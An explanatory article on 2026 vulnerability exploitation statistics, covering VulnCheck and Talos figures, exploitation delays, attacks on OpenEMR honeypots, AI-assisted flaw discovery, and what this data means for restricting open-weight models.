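A company has many more dangerous flaws to fix than it had a year ago, even though the share of flaws that are exploited has stayed near 1.4% during 2026. At that rate, 50,000 flaws would include 700 exploited ones, and 100,000 would include 1,400.

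The share is also steady only within 2026. It was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and has fallen from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, according to Garrity (2026) in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*. It fell because recorded flaws have increased faster than exploited flaws, which have also been increasing for some time.

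The monthly number of newly exploited flaws seems to have risen in the second half of the year. VulnCheck counted 495 from January to June, or about 83 a month. If the November total uses the same definition, attackers began exploiting another 868 in the next four and a half months, or about 193 a month.

Recorded flaws rose 105% in a year, but Cisco Talos found that additions to CISA's shorter list of exploited flaws rose 37%, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Microsoft's October updates covered 1,415 flaws, only one of which attackers were already known to have used. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has finished checking the old code.

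Recent flaws may look safer than they are, because attackers often start using a flaw long after it is published. Among the flaws VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, the median delay was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Many of the October flaws were not yet 80 days old by mid-November, so VulnCheck will probably add some of them later.

Attackers can also move much faster than the median. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes decoy systems that VulnCheck set up with flawed medical-records software. Five new flaws entered the public catalogue on 8 November, and attackers began exploiting them within 24 hours. An estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use this software, and few small clinics can install an update the same day.

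Garrity wrote after the first half of the year that AI's effect had been "real but modest". Attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws he could attribute to AI-assisted searching, about the same share as for flaws in general. He thought giving defenders better models was more likely to help them than to help attackers.

These figures aren't enough to decide whether to restrict open release. They are counts of flaws rather than victims, and one flaw in a popular program can do more damage than a hundred in obscure ones. They also don't include whether an attacker used an open-weight model, a closed one or no AI. It would help if investigators recorded the model whenever they recovered an attacker's files, as they did with the botnet operator who used Gemini. Over a year or two, those records would show how many attacks a restriction on open weights could have affected.
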